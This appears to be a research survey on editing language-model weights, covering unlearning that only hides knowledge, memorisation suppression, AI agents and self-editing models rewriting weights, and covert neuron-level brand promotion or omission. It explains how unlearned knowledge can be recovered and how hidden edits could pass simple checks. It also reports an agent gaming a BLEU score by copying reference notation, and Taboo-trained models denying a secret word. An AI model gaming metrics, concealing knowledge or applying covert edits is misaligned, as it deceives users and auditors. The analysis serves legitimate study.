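Zeroing whole neurons mostly suppressed the answer to one wording of the question. When the wording changed, the model still gave the private fact in three quarters of cases. FeatureErase did much better, but the model still gave the fact for 23 per cent of reworded questions and got 40 per cent of unrelated questions wrong. The comparison doesn't include the unedited model, so it is unclear how many of those errors the edit caused. The models had also learned the facts in a short round of extra training just before the edits, so the results may not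 carry over to facts that a model met many times in its original training.

A memorised passage is harder to target than a single fact because an edit could interrupt it at many different words. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. Switching off one neuron left the famous continuation unchanged, but rewriting that neuron's output vector changed it. This fits the redundancy that Shilov and colleagues found among neurons.

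The method tries to lower one word's score and leave the scores of all other words alone. If $U$ holds the readout vectors of all the tokens and $u_t$ is the one for the unwanted word, the best change to a neuron's output vector in the least-squares sense is

$$\Delta v = \delta\,(UU^{\mathsf T})^{-1}u_t$$

where $\delta$ is the requested change in the neuron's effect on that word. The edit achieves only a fraction of the request, namely

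$$c_t = u_t^{\mathsf T}(UU^{\mathsf T})^{-1}u_t$$

Over the whole vocabulary, these fractions add up to the number of coordinates in the residual stream, so in a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B they would average 4,096 divided by about 128,000, or 3.2 per cent. This helps to explain why Hakimi and colleagues request such extreme values. If a neuron currently adds 1 to a word's score, they request −20, a change of −21. At 3.2 per cent, the actual change would be about −0.67, so the neuron would still add about 0.33.

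The main version of the method looks for the words in a passage where a small edit should have the most effect, and makes at most five changes to output vectors. The researchers tested it on 634 passages that the open model OLMo-7B could reproduce, restoring the original weights before each passage. They had the edited model continue each passage's opening 21 times, using several ways of picking tokens. For 155 passages (24 per cent), at least one continuation still came close to the original. An earlier method, REVS, left 203 passages (32 per cent) recoverable and needed about 75 times as many changes.

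"Close to the original" is a fairly strict standard here. Hakimi and colleagues counted a passage as recovered if its 20 tokens scored at least 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. Changing two well-separated tokens lowers the usual form of BLEU to about 0.71, so some of the suppressed passages may still have been recognisable. All 21 attempts also used the same opening, and they do not claim to have removed the underlying information.

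*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports a similar weakness in methods that delete neurons or weights. In tests on small models, these methods suppressed memorised text but substantially reduced accuracy, particularly in mathematics. When the memorised text was tied to a backdoor trigger, several of the methods failed completely on language models, which often went back to reproducing all of the text.

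### Models trained to forget

Developers also try to remove whole subjects, such as knowledge that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. They usually do this through further training called unlearning, which can change far more weights than the edits above. Shone and Dunlap also examined publicly available models that had been trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

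凤凰网 reports that the researchers tested 23 models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. When the models answered in the usual way, by choosing a letter from A to D, some scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers then left out the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of each answer. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

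The methods lowered the scores in two main ways. One group had an effect similar to a backdoor triggered by cybersecurity text. Such text scrambled the model's internal computation, so it could no longer use its knowledge. The methods that looked most successful on the normal test belonged to this group. An informal 2024 research note, *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, had already described something similar in a method called RMU, which mostly worked by flooding the residual stream with "junk" when the subject was hazardous. Clearing the junk with a simple intervention restored most of the model's coherence.

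The other group blocked the answer late in the network. It included gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely; the related methods NPO and SimNPO; and TAR, which is intended to withstand later retraining. In these models, the right answer seemed to emerge about halfway through the layers, and later layers then suppressed it. Unlearning produced this suppression crudely, by making neurons that respond to all kinds of text 3 to 50 times as active, and in TAR's case hundreds of times.

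Experiments on the models' internals support this account. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. Two other unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the activations in one common direction on cybersecurity questions. Undoing this shift raised the share of right answers in first place from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent. Low scores in the nine models that did not rank the right answer first on most questions therefore may not mean that the answers were erased, since the K-FADE and CUT models also started below half and recovered most of their answers.

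凤凰网 recounts a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then asked about others that nobody could work out from the first set. Accuracy on these questions returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning, so the models must have kept much of the information. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026), from Microsoft, describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten, but different questions and strategic prompts indicated otherwise.

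### A brand the model never names

Suppose someone edits a restaurant's chatbot so that it stops recommending a certain cola. The cola had a probability of 20 per cent on the pizza prompt, and lowering its score by 8 points reduces that to about 0.008 per cent, or one answer in 12,000. A tester would probably conclude that the model never names it. But if the tester describes the cola and offers four brands labelled A to D, the model may still choose the right letter, because the edit lowered only the name's score. One correct choice could be luck, but guessing would produce ten in a row only about once in a million attempts, so that result would show that the model still has the information.

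But a model that fails the list test may still know the answer. The unlearned models did badly on the letters but ranked the full answers correctly. 凤凰网 also mentions models trained on a version of the party game Taboo. These models give hints about a secret word but never say it, and they deny it when somebody guesses correctly. They could hardly give useful hints if they had lost the concept.

Suppression may not be enough to protect private data or remove dangerous knowledge, but it would be enough to hide a competitor or a political party. None of these experiments tested commercial or political omissions, but they suggest that such an edit could pass a simple check. An edited model might leave a cola out of its recommendations but still describe it accurately when asked about it directly, so a tester might conclude that nobody had tampered with the model.

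Users are also less likely to notice an omission than an insertion. An unwanted slogan is visible in the answer, but someone who asks which parties are standing in an election and gets five names has no sign that a sixth is missing. The model may also fill the gap with something plausible. When Shone and Dunlap changed the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer, instead of Gabriel García Márquez.

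Hiding one brand therefore makes the model name the others more often. If the model originally answered the pizza prompt with "beer" 30 per cent of the time and "cola" 20 per cent, removing cola and leaving all other scores unchanged raises beer to 37.5 per cent. A more cautious editor might only halve cola's share, from 20 to 10 per cent. Someone comparing the two versions of the model would need roughly 200 answers from each to have a good chance of noticing the difference, and most customers see only a few answers from one version.

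## Edits chosen by AI agents

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose which weights to change. An AI agent, a language model that can run code and act on the results, can now choose them instead. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent by editing 131,072 of its weights, or 0.016 per cent. They define weight-space programming as a general-purpose language model reading and writing another network's weights without a training loop.

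### How Astra repaired the model

The edited model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It often gets stuck repeating itself until it runs out of tokens. In a review of the study in *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the model's answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, hit the limit of 32,768 tokens.

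The researchers asked Astra to make the model better at mathematics. Astra could inspect and change the weights in a Python session and run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, Honnibal (2026) stresses that this differs from other experiments in the same study, in which Astra read raw numbers without any tools. Those experiments used much smaller networks, with 17,000 to 172,000 weights.

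*LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) reports that Astra wrote four pairs of texts to compare looping with normal reasoning, measured which weights contributed to the looping, and tried weakening them. Astra traced the loops to one direction in the residual stream, which the MLPs of layers 15 and 19 (of 24) were writing. It then changed the output vectors of 64 neurons in each of these two layers. Each output vector has 1,024 weights, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights.

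Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared the published weights with the originals and found that the edit has the form

$$W' = W - 6\,u\,(u^{\mathsf T}W)$$

where $W$ contains only the 64 output vectors and $u$ is the repetition direction. Without the 6, this would be directional ablation. With it, the neurons write −5 times their original amount along $u$. In the earlier example with $u = (1, 0)$ and an old output of $(3, 2)$, ablation gives $(0, 2)$, but Astra's edit gives $(-15, 2)$.

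The edited neurons therefore counteract repetition, which can offset what the rest of the model still writes along $u$. Their effect is stronger when the model is looping. In the original model, these neurons wrote 40 to 56 per cent more along $u$ on looping text than on answers that ended normally, and the edit reverses and enlarges their output in that direction.

The table gives the results that Maier reports, in per cent.

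| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 accuracy | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K accuracy (school-level word problems) | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval accuracy (following instructions) | 21.0 | 62.3 |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93 | 33 |

### What the repair shows about Astra

Takehi and colleagues believe that Astra worked out what parts of the network compute and changed them accordingly. The fall in unfinished answers supports this, since removing the cause of the loops would have that effect. The edited model also got better at following instructions. As a control, the researchers gave Astra the same task with Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. That model's accuracy rose only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent. The researchers released complete logs, and an engineer at Hugging Face used them to rebuild the edited model. Syed also tested the published version and got 55.7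 per cent on MATH-500, somewhat higher than originally reported.

The result may have involved some luck, however. Takehi and colleagues ran Astra once for each number of permitted batches. With 25 batches instead of 50, Astra's edit reached only 14.1 per cent on MATH-500 and did worse on IFEval than one it found with 10 batches. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) also warns that an agent may improve a benchmark score by searching for edits, without understanding the network.

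Critics objected that Astra didn't have to discover the problem, because the prompt named it. Qwen's documentation also warned of loops. A later paper, *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this mattered less than it might seem. Its standard prompt told Astra to find out why the model failed and mentioned repetition only as one possibility. Two searches that started with this prompt raised MATH-500 accuracy by 29.45 and 27.30 percentage points. A third, in which Astra was told at the start to focus on loops, gained only 5.00 points. Three searches are too few to show that a narrow prompt is worse, but the first two show that Astra didn't need one.

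A more serious objection is that the model could already do the mathematics. Takehi and colleagues accept this and describe the edit as letting the model finish answers it could already work out. Changing a setting has much the same effect. Syed switched off the model's written reasoning without changing any weights and measured 41.0 per cent on MATH-500. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) mentions an audit in which configuration changes also recovered much of the performance. The original study didn't compare its edit with such alternatives.

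Goedecke objects that Astra's method was ordinary activation steering, which a competent human researcher could have done. The edit supports this description, since it uses a direction derived from contrasting texts and a standard formula with a larger multiplier. Honnibal agrees that human engineers do this kind of work all the time, but adds that AI models from a year or two earlier would have failed at it.

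Goedecke is probably wrong, though, to say that the model began to loop only after about 32,000 tokens and so failed only on problems that needed more than that. In Syed's tests, the unedited model finished its reasoning within 4,096 tokens on only one or two of 500 problems. After one of Syed's own edits, half of the answers took fewer than 1,200 tokens. The loops therefore kept the model from finishing many problems that it could solve quickly.

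### One neuron in the last layer

In the study by Hu and colleagues, the smallest edit that Astra found changed 1,023 weights and raised MATH-500 accuracy from 8.35 to 37.80 per cent. They all belong to the output vector of one neuron in the last layer. The vector has 1,024 weights, but one stayed the same after rounding.

Astra built the edit from the readout vectors of two lists of words. The words in the first list express doubt ("Wait", "However", "But", "Maybe", "Perhaps"), and those in the second move an argument forward ("Therefore", "Thus", "So", "Now", "The", "First", "Next", "Let"). Astra averaged the vectors for each list, subtracted the second average from the first and scaled the result to length 1. It then subtracted this vector from the neuron's output vector. When the neuron's activation is positive, the neuron now makes words of doubt less likely relative to words in the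 second list.

This is almost the same operation as the toy advertisement in the section on arithmetic, which added a brand's readout vector to a neuron's output vector. In the last layer, only the final normalisation comes between the neuron and the scores, so the edit's effect on a word is unusually easy to predict. Its effect on a whole answer is harder to predict, and Astra had to test many candidates. Astra's first attempt to redirect a neuron in this layer lowered correct answers from 6 out of 48 to 1.

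Astra also ran controls on the successful neuron, using the same 48 practice problems and a limit of 8,192 tokens.

| Change to the neuron | Correct answers out of 48 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Subtract the doubt direction | 20 |
| Switch the neuron off | 4 |
| Add half of the doubt direction | 0 |
| Use a random direction of the same length | 10 |

Switching the neuron off didn't help, so it didn't cause the loops. Astra used it as a convenient place from which to write something new. The direction seems to matter too, although testing a single random direction on 48 problems gives only weak evidence. The gain is much better established. On 1,152 further practice problems, the edit raised the number of correct answers from 126 to 484. It corrected 377 answers and made 19 correct answers wrong.

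The two other searches edited the same MLP output matrix but changed far more weights. The one that gained 5.00 points changed about a million, and the one that gained 27.30 points changed about two million. Changing more weights therefore doesn't necessarily produce a larger gain.

Results were much weaker elsewhere. Hu and colleagues ran 16 searches on two Qwen models and seven benchmarks, and in six of them Astra kept the original weights because it couldn't confirm an improvement. The larger model, with 9 billion weights, already scored 97.70 per cent on MATH-500, and the best edit Astra found lowered that score slightly. Its largest gain on any of the seven benchmarks was about 3 points.

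### Choosing weights by gradient

Syed tested whether finding such an edit requires an advanced AI model. Syed started with the small Qwen model's own correct answers to practice problems. For every weight in the main matrices, Syed calculated the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change to that weight would affect the model's error on these answers. Syed then trained only the weights with the largest gradients, and compared the result with training the same number of randomly chosen weights.

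The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

| Weights trained | How Syed chose them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 15.4% |
| 140 | Largest gradients | 39.0% |
| 1,398 | Largest gradients | 42.9% |
| 1,398 | At random | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | Largest gradients | 45.5% |
| 139,750 | At random | 43.4% |

Success depended almost entirely on which weights were chosen when the edit changed about 1,400 of them, but random positions worked almost as well with about 140,000, roughly the size of Astra's original edit. For this fault, training can therefore succeed almost anywhere in the model with an edit to 0.016 per cent of it. Syed didn't test any sizes in between, so it is unclear at what size position stops mattering.

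Most of the weights in the 1,398-weight edit read from four internal channels whose values hardly vary with the text. The model's linear layers have no bias terms, so it can't simply add a constant. But if a channel always has a value near 2, raising a weight that reads from it by 0.1 adds about 0.2 at every token. In Syed's notation, the vector that an edit adds in one layer is

$$b = \sum_c \mu_c\,\Delta_c$$

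where $\mu_c$ is the average value of channel $c$ and $\Delta_c$ is the change to the column of weights that reads from it. To test this explanation, Syed trained an edit confined to the four columns, then replaced it with three fixed vectors added to the unedited model while it ran. On 96 problems, the fixed vectors scored 45.8 per cent, the edit 42.7 and the original model 11.5. This weight edit was thus largely a stored steering vector, the conversion that the earlier mathematics predicted for models without bias terms.

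Astra's edit is different because its effect depends on the text. It did better than the 1,398-weight edit when the model could write long answers. In Syed's tests with a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1 per cent and the 1,398-weight edit scored 45.7 per cent. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Astra's scored 6.7 per cent and the other scored 39.5 per cent. Astra's edit let the model reason at length, but about a third of the answers still ran out of tokens. Syed's edit usually made the model stop early, and its answers were more often wrong.

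Combining Astra's edit with the 139,750-weight edit at half strength gave 62.2 per cent. Syed picked the best of three strengths using the test problems, so the figure is probably a little too high, but it is still far above the 41.0 per cent the model scores with reasoning switched off. Changing that setting recovers many of the lost answers, but it can't replace working through a problem at length.

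### Random edits of the same size

Syed trained weights at random positions, but this still adjusts them towards a goal. A stricter control puts random values into the weights to test whether any disturbance of the same size would help. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) ran this control on edits by an agent based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheaper model than Astra. The agent edited Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to improve its solutions to differential equations, and could change at most 131,072 weights.

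The score was each answer's BLEU overlap with a reference solution. In three separate runs, the agent's edits raised BLEU by 24 to 32 per cent on new second-order equations and by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5 on equations with a polynomial right-hand side. Random edits of the same size changed BLEU by less than 0.01, while the agent's edits raised it by at least 0.11.

But the solutions were no more likely to be correct, which the researchers discovered only when they substituted them into the equations in a separate check. The agent, which could see only a score, had found that the references put brackets around subscripts and powers, and had raised the score by making the model do the same.

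This unintended result is useful evidence about promotional edits because the agent had made the model favour one notation over another. In one run, it trained a detector on 85 neurons in the last layer to identify when the model was about to use either notation. It then edited those neurons to raise the scores of the preferred tokens and lower those of the alternatives. The detector gave a false alarm in only 0.3 per cent of cases. Another run needed only 3,072 weights because it changed the vectors of two tokens.

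Prompting the model to use the reference style had no such effect, even with two examples. None of its 119 answers to the second-order test equations used the requested subscripts. In a model this small, a weight edit can apparently enforce a preference even when an instruction fails to.

Koltcov and colleagues also had the agent improve the model at sorting short comments by emotion, a task where the score does measure correct answers. The model's F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy and runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451. The researchers then used ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to set the values in the rows of weights that the agent had chosen, and the model scored 0.424. The agent's main contribution was therefore choosing where to edit and in what form, since a routine calculation could then set the weights about as well. The study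 didn't establish whether an automatic search could have made those choices too.

### A model that edits itself

In most of these experiments, a stronger model edited a weaker one. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead gave four Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights, access to their own weights. Each model could run code, test changes on practice problems and compare its internal activations on successful and failed answers. The software blocked training, and edits affected only the test runs, so the model choosing the edits stayed the same throughout a session.

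An edit raised the largest model's accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. It added 0.5 to one set of bias values in every linear-attention layer, a kind of layer that keeps a running summary of earlier text instead of looking back at each token. These biases help to control how quickly the summary fades. Raising them makes it fade faster, which might weaken a repeating pattern. Fewer answers ran out of tokens after the edit, so this improvement also came at least partly from helping the model to finish.

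This was the best of eight sessions that included a final check on reserved practice problems. The model withdrew its edit in five of them. Fan and colleagues report that the accuracy of "the model in use" rose over the eight sessions and never fell, which shows that the model could usually recognise a bad edit. Because every session began from the original weights, the result doesn't show that one improvement made the next one easier.

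The smaller models failed in different ways. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and most of its code didn't run. The other two added random noise to parts of their weights. The 4-billion model's edits broke it, and it withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with size. This is plausible, but each smaller model had only one session on its own weights.

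In another test, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of each model with strong noise, which reduced its accuracy to zero. Only the 27-billion-parameter model found the damaged matrix. It limited the most extreme weights there and in 19 other matrices, which raised accuracy to 33.0 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the undamaged model. When the researchers later applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0 per cent, so the unnecessary changes to the other 19 had removed much of the benefit.

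### The skill and cost of finding an edit

These experiments suggest that finding a small edit takes little computing if one can run the model and measure success. Syed trained each edit in two to nine minutes on one graphics processor, and 50 training examples were enough. The whole project, including failed and unrelated runs, cost about $49. The best sessions in Fan and colleagues' study took a few hours on one processor. Hu and colleagues' searches needed more computing because each search could make 50 requests, each for up to 512 answers.

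Using an agent mainly reduces the expertise needed to edit a model. Someone with Goedecke's knowledge could have planned the Qwen repair, but an agent lets a person without that knowledge attempt a similar one. The person still needs access to the weights and a reliable way to measure success. Measuring success is easy for an advertiser, who can count how often the model names the brand.

Agents still depend heavily on testing. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) tested Astra on several versions of 210 tasks involving small networks, for 1,461 scored attempts. Astra passed all 448 attempts in which the weights alone determined the right answer, but only 514 of the 742 that depended on how a network behaved on real data Astra couldn't see. When the task was to edit an existing network, it passed 15 of 15 attempts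 of the first kind and 23 of 43 of the second. Astra could calculate what a change does inside a network far more reliably than it could predict the change's effect on data it hadn't seen. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on a sample of the hardest tasks.

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested several AI models on 42 tasks and concluded that leading agents "cannot yet patch language models" or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. This fits the failed attempts on Gemma and the small gains on the 9-billion-parameter model, but seems to contradict the Qwen repair. An agent can repair a language model that has a suitable fault, but so far has had much less success improving one that doesn't.

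### Why releasing an ability is easier than adding knowledge

The looping model failed on hundreds of problems for the same reason, so one change could help with all of them. Many different changes would work, which gives a search a good chance of finding one. Astra reversed a direction in the middle layers, rewrote one neuron in the last layer and made two much larger edits there, while Syed's training stored constant vectors in the first three layers.

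Adding a new fact requires a much more specific edit, because the edit must not change what the model says about similar subjects, and each additional fact needs its own input pattern and output.

Syed's smallest edit also contains too little information to have added much knowledge. Storing its 140 new 16-bit values takes 280 bytes, and recording which weights they belong to takes about 400 more. That is roughly the size of a short paragraph of text, far too little to teach a model the mathematics in MATH-500. When Syed switched off written reasoning, the edited models scored 40.2 to 41.4 per cent, about the same as the original.

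Results on harder tests were similar. The model solved none of 64 problems from a difficult mathematics competition, with or without Hu and colleagues' one-neuron edit. The small Qwen model scored zero on multi-step scientific programming both before and after an edit made for that task.

Agents can also edit a model so that it no longer needs examples to do a task. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave agents examples of six tasks and asked them to edit weaker models to do the tasks without examples. In most runs, the agents measured how examples in the prompt shifted the residual stream, then wrote that shift into the weights. The edited models were as accurate as models fine-tuned on the same examples, but did worse when the wording changed. Here too, the edit stored a response that the model could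 already produce, in this case when shown examples.

A promotional edit that strengthens a well-known drink's existing link with pizza would resemble the Qwen repair. Promoting an unknown brand would be closer to adding a new fact.

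## Making a model advertise from the inside

In *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to promote real brands, such as Hyatt and Nike, by finding the neurons that make a model name a brand and amplifying them while the model wrote its answers. They propose that a chatbot company could auction this service to advertisers, who would bid for the number of neurons to amplify. Their method does not change the stored weights, but most of it would translate directly into a weight edit.

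### How to find a brand's neurons

Yun and colleagues began with unfinished sentences that lead naturally to a brand. One of those for Hyatt was "When travelers want a dependable premium hotel brand, I usually recommend". They wrote several for each brand, so that a neuron couldn't score highly just because it reacts to one particular wording. On each sentence, neuron $i$ receives the score

$$A_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{i,t} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \log P(y_t)}{\partial (\alpha h_{i,t})}\, d\alpha$$

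where $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the brand name, $h_{i,t}$ is the neuron's activation just before token $t$, and $\alpha$ raises that activation from zero to its normal value. The sum is there because many names take several tokens. Qwen3, for example, splits "Hyatt" into "Hy" and "att".

If only this neuron changes along the way, the integral for the score simplifies to the log-probability of the name with the neuron on minus its log-probability with the neuron off. A score of 0.69 means the neuron doubles the probability of the name.

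A neuron that supports any hotel name would score well for both Hyatt and its rivals. The researchers therefore averaged each neuron's score for Hyatt over the sentences and subtracted its average score for competing brands. A neuron that scores 0.9 for Hyatt and 0.8 for the competitors gets 0.1, so it ranks below one that scores 0.3 for Hyatt and 0 for the competitors. When several advertisers bid for the same answer, a further step penalises neurons that make the other bidders' names either more or less likely. This also removes neurons that would help Hyatt by making a rival's name less likely.

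The score for "att" assumes that "Hy" is already in the text, so a neuron can score well by helping to finish the name without helping to start it. Switching off one neuron at a time can miss neurons that compensate for one another, like the six that make a model choose a vowel after "an".

### Doubling the activations

Each time the model predicted a token, the researchers doubled the chosen neurons' activations at the latest position in the text. They controlled the strength of the promotion by varying the number of neurons from 0 to 800 in steps of 100. In Llama 3 8B, one of the three models they tested, 800 is about 0.17 per cent of all MLP neurons. If 100 neurons each add 0.03 to a brand's score, doubling their activations adds another 3 points, as in the earlier toy calculation.

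The multiplier worked only in a narrow range. In tests with 30 pairs of brands on Qwen3-4B, values of 1.5 or less had little effect, and at 3 the model often collapsed into repeating the brand names.

To keep the model stable with several advertisers at once, the researchers then shrank the layer's list of activations back to its original length. If the chosen neurons account for a tenth of the squared length, doubling them raises the squared length by 30 per cent, so the correction multiplies every activation by about 0.88. The brand neurons then have 1.75 times their normal activation, and every other neuron in the layer loses 12 per cent, which slightly weakens whatever else the layer was contributing to the answer.

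Doubling a neuron's output vector has the same effect as doubling its activation, so the promotion could be stored in the model's weights. For 800 neurons of Llama 3 8B, this would change about 3.3 million weights, or 0.04 per cent of the model. The stored version would also act while the model reads the user's question, whereas Yun and colleagues amplified the neurons only at the last token. It couldn't include the rescaling, because the right correction depends on the text. They did not test a stored version, so it is unclear how much these differences matter.

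### Competing brands

The researchers tested 100 pairs of brands on each of the three models, with three prompts for each pair. They also tested 20 groups of three brands on Qwen3-4B. The more of a brand's neurons they amplified, the more often the answers mentioned that brand. The number of neurons they amplified for a rival had less effect.

Yun and colleagues describe this as "near-perfect independence" and say that the brands occupy nearly perpendicular parts of the model's activation space. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because it consists mainly of heatmaps that average over many pairs, with each brand's largest increase set to 1. These don't show whether a brand went from one mention to two or from one to ten. An average can also hide strong interference between a few close rivals, the pattern that earlier work found among stored facts. The paper doesn't prove that the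 brands' directions are perpendicular or count the neurons that brands share. Some of the separation must also come from the selection procedure, which penalises shared neurons.

All the test prompts suited every brand in the test, so the study doesn't measure specificity. A question about hotels should activate Hyatt's neurons, but a question about office furniture might too. The project behind Cammarata's essay, summarised in DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), provides some evidence of how selective neurons are. One AI agent described a neuron, and another used only the description to write new texts that should activate it, along with similar texts that shouldn't. In a test of 200 random neurons, where the researchers could evaluate the description, 76 per cent of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11 per cent of the similar texts. If brand neurons are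 about as selective, roughly one in nine prompts that resemble a neuron's topic but fall outside it would strongly activate that neuron. An edit to hundreds of neurons would then probably have a small effect on the answers to many related questions.

### What the promotion looked like and what it cost

In one example, a user who has seen news of a humanitarian crisis asks where to donate, and the Red Cross and Unicef are the bidders. Unicef's strength stays fixed. The table shows three options on the Red Cross's menu. An advertiser's value for clicks ranges from 0 to 1.

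| Neurons amplified | Price | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Mentions the Red Cross briefly |
| 200 | 0.372 | Gives more detail, with a link to the official website |
| 700 | 0.4191 | Puts this material much earlier |

The model already named the Red Cross without any amplification, so the neurons strengthened an existing association.

To measure the cost to users, the researchers had another language model rate each answer's relevance and coherence, and also how likely a user would be to click. Two people had scored the examples that guided these ratings. A small neural network then set the prices so as to maximise

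$$\text{revenue} + w \times \text{answer quality}$$

where a larger $w$ gives more weight to the user. Raising $w$ improved the quality ratings and reduced revenue. In one of two published examples, revenue eventually fell to zero, while in the other it stayed high even when quality was also high. Yun and colleagues explain the difference by how far the answers that attract the most clicks are from the answers that users would like best. How much quality an advertisement costs therefore depends on the brands and the question, and the study doesn't give a general figure.

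The measurements are also lenient towards advertising. No users took part, and a language model estimated the clicks. Most of the experiments only count how often the brand appears, and the broken model that repeated brand names scored very well on that measure. The quality rating covers relevance and coherence, so a fluent recommendation would not score lower for hiding that somebody had paid for it.

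### Golden Gate Claude and the Coca-Cola demonstration

Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude, is the best-known case of a concept spreading into unrelated answers. Claude has an internal feature, a pattern across many neurons, that is normally active when the conversation concerns the Golden Gate Bridge or San Francisco. Anthropic amplified this feature in all conversations, and the model started to bring up the bridge everywhere. Bissell (2025) of Goodfire recounts the case in the talk *Why you should care about AI interpretability*.

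Yun and colleagues' method is less likely to promote a brand in unrelated answers because it multiplies activations. Doubling an activation of zero leaves it at zero, so a brand neuron that is inactive during a question about taxes stays inactive. Holding a feature at a high level pushes the model toward the brand by the same amount whatever the subject is. The same choice exists for weight edits. Enlarging the output vectors of existing neurons limits the promotion to the subjects that normally activate them, while storing a constant vector would promote the brand in the tax answer too.

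Bissell also used Goodfire's Ember software to make a Llama model recommend Coca-Cola when asked which drinks go well with pizza. The software monitored a feature for beverages and consumer brands while the model answered. After a general introduction, the answer turned to soft drinks and the feature became active. The software then inserted an instruction to act as an assistant for the Coca-Cola Company and recommend the company's drinks. The model went on to call Coca-Cola a classic match for pizza.

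The software only read the feature, without changing the activations or the weights, and an ordinary written instruction caused the promotion, though from the outside it looks like an advertisement built into the model. The timing was new, since the user saw one continuous answer. Bissell guessed that the model would otherwise have recommended a generic cola but did not show an unmodified answer. A Llama model might well name Coca-Cola anyway, so the demonstration doesn't establish that the instruction changed the recommendation. It was an illustration for software developers, and no company was reported to be using it for advertising.

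### The search for an advertisement in one weight

No one is widely known to have made a language model advertise by changing a single weight. Cammarata's claims about readable neurons make such an edit sound more feasible, but the experiments DeepTech describes concern whole neurons and their connections.

Some experiments have come close to making a model advertise by changing a single neuron. The website *Neuron Persona Library* reports how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 MLP neurons was pushed up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4 per cent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it said it was a smallpox virus when one neuron was pushed up.

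These were very strong pushes. The first attempt added the neuron's output direction at 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream, and the software tried weaker settings only if the reply was incoherent. The replies were also somewhat unstable. When the researchers repeated 580 clear cases with the prompts grouped differently, 536 came out the same. A language model sorted the replies, and no human checked its labels. Still, the experiment shows that one neuron's output vector can put a particular subject into an answer that wouldn't normally contain it. The experiment didn't involve brands, and it used activation steering with a vector of 4,096 numbers, which is very different from changing one stored weight.

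In *These neurons control territorial claims*, Benson steered something closer to a preference. Strengthening or weakening any one of 14 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B changed which country the model named as the owner of certain territories, or whether it called them disputed. The published prompts are ones where each neuron's influence is visible, so they don't show how often the same change would work on other questions.

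The closest result with stored weights is an edit by GPT-6 Astra, which changed 1,023 weights in one neuron and made words of doubt less likely. Changing the neuron's input instead of its output might reduce such an edit to a single weight. Suppose the neuron's activation is its gate times a second factor, and the gate is 3 on text about drinks and nearly zero elsewhere. Suppose also that one coordinate of the stream is close to 2 on every text, like the four steady channels Syed found in the small Qwen model. Raising the weight that connects this coordinate to the second factor by 0.5 then adds about 1 to that factor, and about 3 to the activation on text about drinks. If each unit of activation adds 1 point to a brand's score, the edit raises the score by about 3 points on text about drinks and barely changes it on other subjects.

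The calculation depends on finding a neuron whose gate opens for drinks in general and whose output vector favours one brand. Models may contain few such neurons. The smallest group Yun and colleagues amplified had 100 neurons, so their results don't show whether one would have been enough for any of their brands. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although the competing answers are weaker for a recommendation than for a fact. A single-weight advertisement for a famous brand is therefore plausible, but nobody seems to have demonstrated one. It is much less likely for an unknown brand.

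### Naming, ranking and persuading

A promotional edit could make a model mention a brand when drinks come up, recommend it over all others, or argue for it persuasively. Each of these goals requires a larger change to the answer than the one before.

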